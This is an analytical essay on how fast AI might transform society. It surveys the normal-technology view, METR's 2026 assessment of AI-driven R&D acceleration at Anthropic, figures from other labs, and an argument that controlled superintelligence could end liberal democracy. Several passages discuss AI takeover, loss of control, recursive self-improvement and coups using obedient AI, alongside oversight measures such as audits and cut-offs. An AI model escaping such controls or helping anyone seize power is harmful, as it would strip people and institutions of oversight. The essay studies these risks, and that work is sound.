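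"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" asks readers to imagine all the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 arriving in a decade, while people think and organise no faster than before. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days. If a similar crisis took as long to negotiate but technology moved ten times as fast, weapons could change by more than four months' worth of ordinary progress before it ended.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of challenges includes coups, new weapons, AI takeover, the rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space. They accept that a well-behaved superintelligence could solve some of these problems for us, as people commonly reply. But they argue that others would come before superintelligence, and that some choices would be hard to reverse, such as who controls the first robot army or who first claims the asteroids. They also argue that people negotiate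 more fairly about such things before they know who will win.

The commitment that should be revised in this case is the habit of making policy one problem at a time, after each has become clear. There are good reasons for this habit, since lawmakers who regulate a technology before it exists often misunderstand it. The risk of misunderstanding is smaller for rules about who may decide than for rules about particular machines. For example, a legislature can require several independent officials to consent before the army uses a new AI system inside the country, without predicting what the system will be able to do.

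## Forecasters and policy thinkers who expect society to change slowly

MacAskill and Moorhouse worried about a century of technology arriving within ten years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that even if many inventions arrived at once, society would change slowly, because people first have to turn inventions into products and then learn to work with them. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, the same month "AI 2027" came out. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They reject the idea of a fast takeoff and think the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent.

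### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four processes that forecasts about AI often run together:

| Process | What happens | What slows it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new AI methods | Costly hardware, and a habit of crowding around popular ideas | The field neglected neural networks for decades |
| Innovation | Companies build products from the methods | Mistakes in the real world are expensive, and much know-how is unwritten | Self-driving cars took over two decades |
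| Adoption | A person or firm decides to use a product | People have to change their habits and learn the risks | In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5 percent of working hours |
| Diffusion | Use spreads through society | Firms, laws and social norms have to change | Electric power took about 40 years to make factories much more productive |

Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came after they rearranged the whole building around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

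The process is even slower where mistakes can kill. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting what the doctor already suspected. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting what they will do, and most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

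A shortage of chips for experiments limits how fast AI itself improves, but most of these limits apply later, to how fast AI changes society. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore say that their argument holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. If a drug takes 3 years to discover and 12 to test, for example, an AI that discovers it instantly cuts the total from 15 years to 12.

The historical comparison with electricity is the weakest part of the argument. An AI able to do an engineer's work could help redesign the workplace adopting it, which electricity could not do. It might also fit into an existing job better than a motor fitted into a factory built for steam. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", disputes both the slow diffusion and the speed limits. But AI would not shorten the time a patient's body takes to react to a drug,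 and a legislature would still have to vote.

### Intelligence and power

Bostrom expected a large lead in intelligence to bring a large lead in power. Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment, and point out that people today have vastly more of it than their distant ancestors did, though their brains are much the same. They attribute the difference to knowledge and tools, and regard AI as another tool. They expect people working with AI to keep up with AI working alone in all but a few fields, such as chess, that depend on very fast calculation. To let others test their view, they predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

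Narayanan and Kapoor also divide the loss of control into two steps, in which AI first becomes more capable and then acquires power. Writers who expect superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone could prevent the second step, so they try to give AI safe goals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep growing, and concentrate on preventing the second step. They want organisations to audit and monitor AI systems, give each one access only to what its task requires, and install automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading when a stock market crashes.

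This should reassure people who fear a machine acting alone much more than people who fear a coup. If tools make people powerful, a small group with far better AI than everyone else also has far more power. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and needs separate study. That is a reasonable limit for one essay, but it excludes the robot armies and disabled submarines that worried Davidson and Aschenbrenner.

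### Open models

Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation, the use of licences, export controls or bans on publishing models to limit who can obtain powerful AI. They prefer resilience, society's capacity to absorb a shock and keep working. Because a request for a persuasive email does not show whether it came from a marketer or a fraudster, they would put more effort into email filters and less into making the model refuse. In biology they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and control dangerous materials, which would also help against terrorists who have no AI.

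The two approaches conflict most clearly over open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. If a company publishes them, anyone can download, run and modify the model, and the company cannot take it back. Suppose a company must decide whether to publish a model that can do a good deal of AI research. On the normal-technology view, publication has large benefits because hospitals and small software firms could use the model to find their own security flaws, outside scientists could study it, and no single company would control it. Someone who expects a hard takeoff would worry that a careless group could use the model to start its own feedback loop, which was Alexander's objection to openness in 2015.

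Narayanan and Kapoor write that open models make normal AI easier to govern but risk releasing a superintelligence that nobody controls, and they doubt that a compromise would work. They recommend that governments cautiously encourage openness for now and be ready to change course. Changing course would be difficult in a hard takeoff. A government might have only a few months to notice that anything had changed, and banning new releases would not undo earlier ones.

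Open models would also do less to keep power divided in a hard takeoff. In 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that they were at most a few months behind the best closed ones. That gap is too short for anyone to get very far ahead at an ordinary pace of progress, but it could be an enormous lead in a hard takeoff. Someone who expects a hard takeoff and mainly fears a coup therefore has reason to want several rival institutions to have access to the newest system, because publishing an older one would not be enough.

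Narayanan and Kapoor also argue from the liberal principle that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and estimates of the risk from AI differ by orders of magnitude. This is a serious objection to licensing AI research based on a forecast. However, publishing a dangerous model also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, and they may reasonably reject the publisher's belief that it is safe.

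The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain once defended a similar preference for waiting. His "procrastination principle" was to let people build and deal with problems as they arise, and he credits it with the internet and Wikipedia. In an October 2026 interview with the Harvard Gazette, *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, he says he is much less certain of the principle for AI, though he also distrusts anyone with a firm timetable.

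### What Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2026

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained why it was hard to find a middle ground between their view and "AI 2027". But the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) found one in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, where he argued that AI is normal for jobs and abnormal for risk. Economic growth was average and American unemployment was below 5 percent, but he thought the dangers in hacking and biology might justify keeping some products off the market.

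Narayanan and Kapoor replied the same month in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* Their most important clarification is that slow diffusion supports their claim about jobs but not their claim about misuse, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. Their case on misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares.

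They call a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who did not cause them, or bypasses the normal process of lawmaking. They expect such measures to expand, because a government trying to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to restrict open models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers between countries. They recall that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software, which later made online banking possible, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. They also concede that resilience requires many agencies to cooperate, which the federal government has not been good at.

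Two months later, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine learning conference in Seoul that the framework is correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He thought companies could achieve recursive self-improvement in the laboratory, but denied that this would suddenly put everyone out of work. He distinguished recursive self-improvement from humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence, and argued that none of the four implies any other. For example, he estimated that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's job, so if AI made that third instantaneous, the whole job would go one and a half times as fast.

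In August, Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, tested how close AI was to improving itself. They gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' human authors reviewed the results and rejected both. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and spent less than half of their budget for using AI models. The sample was only two papers, the reviewers knew that AI had written what they were reading, and companies have since released stronger models. Kirgis and colleagues say people should expect dramatic gains in AI progress if the remaining obstacles prove easy to remove.

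Narayanan and Kapoor have not changed their minds. The 2025 essay had already allowed that self-improvement might speed up AI methods without limit. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview, Narayanan still expects the effects to take decades, and he defended that view again in October on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026). But he and Kapoor now describe it more narrowly, as a forecast about work and the economy that could fail if AI research changes abruptly. They rely on separate arguments about security.

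### AI companies need not wait for anyone else

The strongest reply to the normal-technology view is that AI research can speed up before society has adopted much AI. An AI company invents the method, builds the product and is the first to use it. It needs no regulator's permission to let a model write research code, and a failed experiment wastes some computing time but doesn't kill anyone. Its own staff have the unwritten know-how and can reorganise their work whenever a better model arrives.

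Adoption inside at least one company has been much faster than the 40 years the factories took. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that Claude, the company's AI, wrote over 80 percent of the code merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted that the effective workforce of each leading company would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, most of it AI.

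AI companies have some diffusion problems too. As Claude wrote more code, human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic. Customers also compete with researchers for chips, as Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology points out in the Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* If the rest of the economy is slow to use AI, more chips are free for research in the short run, although the company also earns less money to buy new ones.

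The reply works only against people who use slow diffusion to argue that AI itself will improve slowly, which Narayanan and Kapoor mostly do not. They would answer that a superb AI inside one company is still an invention and has yet to affect anyone else. This is a good answer for medicine and employment, but a company able to act directly on other people's computers could affect those people without their cooperation.

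### A pilot survey on years of progress in one

In August 2025, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute published a small study that asked separately whether AI progress would speed up and whether society would then change drastically. Eight participants were experts in forecasting AI. Of these, one had a doctorate in computer science, another had a master's degree in a related subject, and three more had done machine learning research. The other ten participants were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in general forecasting tournaments.

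The main question was about effective compute, which is the combined measure of chips and algorithms in Davidson's 2023 model. Participants estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would fit three years of progress into each year. For example, if effective compute had grown tenfold a year, it would have grown a millionfold over the six years, and matching that in two years would require it to grow a thousandfold a year.

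| Question | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events in society | Above 18% | Below 0.5% |

Superforecasters and AI experts both thought that improvements in training and tuning finished models might speed up sharply, but that much faster growth in physical computing power was unlikely. Evidence that AI could do month-long research projects brought the two groups' views close together, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed theirs. The AI experts thought acceleration was more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, while some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

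The experts and superforecasters agreed about acceleration but disagreed about what it would do to society. The experts' median forecasts for extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year or a disaster on the scale of Covid, were at least 36 times as high as the superforecasters'. The gap stayed wide even when both groups assumed that progress had become ten times faster. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and they expected AGI to change energy use massively. The superforecasters were split on whether a threefold acceleration meant AGI, and they thought that physical and technical barriers, along with human intervention, would prevent such extreme results.

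The median of eight experts' answers is the average of the middle two, so one person's change of mind could move it considerably. METR warns that the sample does not represent experts in general and that answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude. A good general forecasting record does not settle whom to trust either, because in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 developments about as well as people who expected it later.

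A more recent forecast is far higher but answers a different question. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in 2026 that there was a 60 percent chance of an AI able to create its own successor, with no human involvement, by the end of 2028. The last two-year period that counts for METR's question also ends then, so it has to begin by January 2027. An AI that first met Clark's test in December 2028 would arrive too late to have much effect on the outcome of METR's question. Acceleration could also come well before full automation, so neither forecast can be derived from the other.

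The study's measures of social change are also a poor guide to political danger. A coup might succeed without noticeably affecting the world's energy use, and without a disaster like Covid. Someone could accept all the superforecasters' numbers and still fear that a few people would use AI to take over a government.

### Power may not have to wait

Other scholars also doubt that society will change quickly. The economist Amitrajeet Batabyal finds Narayanan and Kapoor's case compelling (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Lee Vinsel told a meeting of historians in November that people are adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable" (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, 2026). Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi criticise writers who expect AGI to do away with human institutions and leave only progress (*AI as Social Technology*, 2026).

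Anthropic takes recursive self-improvement more seriously than any of them, but it concedes much of this. Favaro and Clark write that even an AI able to build its own successors would still have to wait decades to learn a drug's long-term effects, and could not hold elections earlier than a constitution allows. They expect such delays to set the pace of change that most people feel, however fast AI research moves.

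This argument is strong when applied to the economy. It gives good reason to doubt any forecast in which economic output surges soon after AI research speeds up, unless the forecast explains how factories, hospitals and regulators would keep up.

Slow diffusion keeps power balanced only if it slows those who might misuse AI and those who check them about equally. Courts and legislatures are slow adopters too, and a long wait for the next election helps whoever is misusing AI. If AI becomes ten times as efficient each year, a security agency using the newest system gets a hundred times as much work from each chip as the legislators who oversee it with a two-year-old system.

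Slow diffusion protects against some ways of taking power more than others. A president who wants to replace soldiers with obedient robots needs factories, contracts, training and years of testing, and each gives other people a chance to object. That slowness is a safeguard, at least until a leader claims an emergency and skips the tests. But a company or agency that uses an unreleased model for hacking or political strategy needs only its own staff and chips. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about attackers applies to such a company or agency as well.

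They think even normal AI could do political harm, and they rank concentrated power, mass surveillance and democratic decline above the catastrophes that worry most believers in superintelligence. Their remedy is to spread AI and control over it widely, which takes time. Some of their other proposals could work sooner, including transparency rules for developers and legal protection for whistleblowers, which they recommend whether or not AI turns out to be normal. With those measures, a legislature could learn about a powerful system while it was still inside one company.

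## What measurements inside AI companies showed in 2026

The growth models depend on numbers that only AI companies can supply, such as how much of the research AI already does and whether this has sped up progress. In 2026 Anthropic published some of these numbers and let METR examine many more. Google DeepMind and OpenAI also released figures, but the companies measured different things and did not all reach the same answer.

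### Code, experiments and judgement

Claude's 80 percent share of Anthropic's merged code is probably an undercount. Anthropic could not trace every line to its author, and automatic tools rather than people generated some of the remaining code. The company also reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, because it counts lines and ignores their quality.

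If writing code took half of a researcher's time, and research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, instant code would only let the researcher do twice as much of both. An eightfold rise in code therefore means either that code can partly replace other work, for example by letting people test ideas instead of arguing about them, or that much of the new code is worth little. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used standard economic assumptions to argue that coding agents alone plausibly make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree. Some of the extra code is work that nobody would have done before. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes for one class of error, work that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

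Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and cautions against expecting the same speedup in real training runs. The comparison between models is still informative, but the test covers only work that an AI can easily check for itself, since the goal is fixed and the AI can measure its progress by timing the code.

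It is harder to measure how well an AI chooses what to do next. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed several models the work up to that point, and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. It favored the model in 51 percent of cases for the best model of November 2025 and in 64 percent for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

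But Anthropic had picked moments when the person chose badly. In 127 other moments, where the person's choice was already strong, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. If a researcher faced both kinds equally often, a model with win rates of 64 and 20 percent would make the better choice 42 percent of the time. Such a model would be a poor replacement for the person in charge, though still very useful to work with.

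Claude agents did much better on one open-ended project on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in August had no such rules and failed.

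In September, Anthropic published an index of how much AI had taken over its research and development. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes the scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely on its own. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Claude had reached AL4 for 26 percent of the work by August, up from less than 1 percent in February, but it had not reached AL5 in any area.

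If research requires all the tasks in fixed proportions, making 26 percent of them instant and free speeds it up by a factor of only 1/0.74, or about 1.35. Any larger gain has to come from AI helping people with the other 74 percent. That matches what METR heard at Anthropic in the autumn, that most of the acceleration came from AI assisting people, not from AI working alone.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

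METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on training, staffing and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and METR accepted no payment except free use of Anthropic's models.

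METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, reports that most of the assessment team believed Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The team had started out thinking a large acceleration would be surprising, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on growing compute. That initial view makes it less likely that they simply found what they were looking for.

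The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before that. The evidence depends heavily on unreleased models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes on thezvi that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

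The result also depends on how METR analysed the scores. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gave 1.4. METR says this last number may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to measuring AI progress this way because no scale of AI ability has equal units. If points near the top of an index are easier to gain than points near the bottom, scores will accelerate even when the underlying progress is steady. Benchmarks also leave out a lot of ordinary work. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that they mostly use self-contained tasks with clear answers, while real jobs involve other people and changing goals. METR's conclusion covers only well-specified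 tasks.

METR guessed that AI had caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 2, for example, it would have risen only to about 1.2 without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025.

A new method can also speed up progress without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, around when companies turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before answering. Coding agents were not yet doing much of Anthropic's work then. So a near-doubling in the rate of progress does not by itself indicate recursive self-improvement, and the case for a feedback loop depends on METR's evidence about the cause.

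METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, chips or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. METR also said its main estimate might be too low, because some growth rates seemed to have risen again recently. The estimate might instead be too high, because it relied on a comparison with Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025, which might have been unusually slow.

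METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean outsiders have to trust METR on the most important points. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read the same data differently.

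### Twelve times as productive

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the strongest internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that gain with Claude Mythos 5. The 12-fold figure is the most striking number in METR's report, but also one of the least reliable. The estimates came from interviews and informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system.

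People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the summary of a randomised trial by METR, in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks in early 2025, some with AI and some without. Afterwards they thought AI had made them 20 percent faster, but it had made them 19 percent slower. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown figure is out of date, but there is no reason to think that people have become better at estimating.

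In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, objecting to the small sample and to the wording and framing of the questions. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was a fourfold gain, but Anthropic itself expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, AI progress could be much less than 12 times as fast. If AI makes 55 percent of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job goes only about twice as fast. People may also be reporting how much faster they do the tasks they now give to AI, some of which they would once have skipped. The poll is therefore compatible with METR's doubling, but also with a much smaller or larger effect.

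### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and more investment in the organisation.

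Yet the share of Google's new code generated by AI rose from 25 percent in 2024 to 75 percent by April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Anthropic's share was only slightly higher when it reported in June, so a large share of AI-written code is not enough to show that progress has accelerated.

A month later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to take a different view. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. By this he meant AI helping people to design, train and debug its successors. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and that Kavukcuoglu did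 not say the process could run without people.

These statements could both be true. AI could be a major reason for DeepMind's gains without making them come any faster, if it is supplying the extra research effort that a company needs as ideas get harder to find. Four releases in five weeks are weak evidence of acceleration, because a company can release several versions of the same advance. But Kavukcuoglu may have been describing a change that came after the October report, and he gave no measurement that would show whether he was.

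OpenAI has said it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. In November, it published data on loss in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A lower loss means better predictions. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they were almost three years apart. Losses fell sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and an unreleased model had a lower loss still.

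This is consistent with an acceleration, but the data do not show how much of it came from AI doing research. Ord also suspected that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had tested the models on only a small amount of text.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. In August, the company's public risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version of the report was less definite, with a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

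METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' assessment and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the line for dramatic acceleration.

On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The policy applies if the company observes or expects such an acceleration. Anthropic said it based its decision on its overall pace and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. So the company did not fully accept METR's estimate, though the practical result was the same.

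Acting on the expectation was sensible. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with METR's range of 1.3 to 3, and a company that waited for proof of a doubling might not get it until the pace had doubled again. But the August episode shows a weakness in letting companies judge themselves. The public read that the figure was below 2, while METR had access to a document that treated the question as open.

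### Better algorithms and more chips

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI's suggestion that pretraining loss could be a shared measure for pacing AI development. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, gives his main figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost identical losses, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. The difference comes largely from reinforcement learning, which can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

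Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and many took far fewer. In his post *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he wrote that most of the recent growth in capabilities came from better algorithms. This supports one premise of a software intelligence explosion, that companies can make large gains without ever-larger training runs.

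It does not show that they could do so with a fixed number of chips. Kaplan called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A final training run can be cheap because the company has already paid for thousands of experiments to learn how to do it. Anthropic could keep adding chips throughout 2026, so the dispute over whether a shortage of experiments would stop the feedback loop cannot be settled from its record.

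METR's finding about training compute does allow a rough estimate of how much software progress has sped up. Suppose better software provided half of Anthropic's earlier progress and growing training compute provided the other half. If the total pace has doubled and the contribution from compute has not changed, software progress must have tripled:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 3 = 2.$$

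If the estimate is right, Anthropic reached the pace of Agent-2 in "AI 2027" a few months early. Mowshowitz likewise put METR's result several months ahead of the scenario. But with METR's lower figure of 1.3, software progress would be only 1.6 times as fast as before, roughly Agent-1's pace in early 2026.

### What a doubling shows

At twice the old pace, Anthropic makes a year's progress in six months. In the tenfold case that Chan and colleagues calculated, the same progress would take about five weeks. A government that meets its AI advisers every three months could keep up with the doubled pace, though with difficulty, but at the tenfold pace more than two years of progress would happen between meetings.

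The pace would have to double another 2.3 times to get from twofold to tenfold. One doubling is little evidence of whether or when that will happen. METR's figure of 1.9 compares the average rate before October 2025 with the average since. The pace may have jumped once and then stayed level, or it may have risen throughout the year and still be rising. METR noticed recent increases in some growth rates, which weakly favour the second possibility.

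If the pace doubles once a year from October 2026, it reaches tenfold early in 2029. If the next doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, it reaches tenfold in August 2027. If 2026 was what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, the pace may never reach tenfold.

A hard takeoff starts only at AGI, and by August 2026 Claude had not fully automated any area of Anthropic's research. The 2026 measurements therefore cover the period before any takeoff. They are good evidence that AI can speed up its own development before it can do everything a researcher does, but much weaker evidence about how fast progress would be after that point.

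### Readings that would point to a hard takeoff

Some future measurements would be much more informative than another poll of staff or count of lines of code:

| Measurement | Latest figure in 2026 | What would point to a hard takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress at Anthropic | About twice the earlier rate | Fourfold by mid-2027, with the next doubling quicker still |
| Share of research that AI does entirely alone | None in any measured area | Most of it, including the choice of research questions |
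| AI's next step judged better when the person's was already strong | About 20 percent | Well over half |
| Software gains on a fixed stock of chips | No public figure | Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last |
| Pace at other leading companies | Steady at Google DeepMind in October | The same acceleration, as AI takes over research there |

The fourth row describes the most direct test of a software intelligence explosion. A company could reserve a fixed number of chips for one research programme, let AI do as much of the work as possible and measure how long each doubling of efficiency takes. If the doubling time kept falling for a year, it would be hard to argue that a shortage of chips or the difficulty of finding new ideas was about to stop the process. If it rose while AI was taking over more of the work, a hard takeoff driven by software would look much less likely.

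The share of research that AI does alone could be misleading, because companies will automate the easiest tasks first. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who projected from Anthropic's figures that Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But the rise from 1 to 26 percent may have used up many of the easiest tasks. A pause at 80 or 90 percent would suggest that the remaining tasks are weak links. If the share kept rising but progress did not speed up, the bottleneck would probably be chips or experiments.

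The time between model generations could also help show whether a hard takeoff is near. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. These dates are only a month or two apart, much less than the three months a leading model can take to train. The models may have overlapped in development, and outsiders do not know how much each one contributed to the next. If Anthropic reported that each model had done most of the work on its successor, and that the gains were as large as those between earlier yearly releases, this would be strong evidence that a hard takeoff was close or had begun.

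Outsiders would need these figures quickly. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and published its report a week later. At ten times the old pace, Anthropic would make as much progress in 11 weeks as it used to make in about two years.

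## Whether liberal democracy could survive a hard takeoff

If later measurements did point to a hard takeoff, citizens would want to know whether liberal democracy would survive it. They could also ask whether it would still be the right system, which is a separate question because someone can expect democracy to fail and still think it should survive. People who want to save it also disagree about which part matters most: voting, individual rights, or the rule of law, under which the same laws bind rulers and citizens.

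### Democracy by permission

The bleakest answer about survival comes from Michael Dickens, in *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* (2026). (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) Dickens, an independent researcher, argues roughly as follows:

1. Liberal democracy depends on a balance of power in which no single bad actor can do too much damage.
2. Whoever controls a superintelligence can defeat any opposition.
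3. So once somebody controls one, the balance is gone, and democracy continues only if that person or group allows it.

The argument assumes that the AI is obedient, so solving the technical problem of controlling it would not help. The argument also applies whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds the AI.

Dickens imagines that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, develops the first superintelligence, and that the head of the training programme decides to seize power. The president can order the army to capture the data centres, but the AI defeats the army. Congress can pass a law requiring DARPA to hand over the AI, but DARPA can refuse, and Congress has no army to enforce the law. Dickens uses DARPA only as a stand-in, and thinks it more likely that the government would take the AI from a private company in the name of national security.

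One objection to Dickens's argument is that elected governments already depend on their armed forces not to overthrow them. Aschenbrenner pointed out that the American military could already overthrow Congress. But a plotter would need a great many of its 1.3 million active-duty members to agree, while in the DARPA example one official is enough. Most of the strength of Dickens's argument comes from that difference.

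Dickens concludes that the result would in effect be a global dictatorship. That goes a step further than the premises, because the controller might never interfere with anyone. The philosopher Philip Pettit would say that the citizens were still unfree, as a slave is unfree under a kind master who could change his mind. A practical worry is that every later controller would have to show the same restraint. If the chance of abuse is only 2 percent a year, the chance of at least one abuse in 50 years is about 64 percent.

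### Rivals, officials and the atomic bomb

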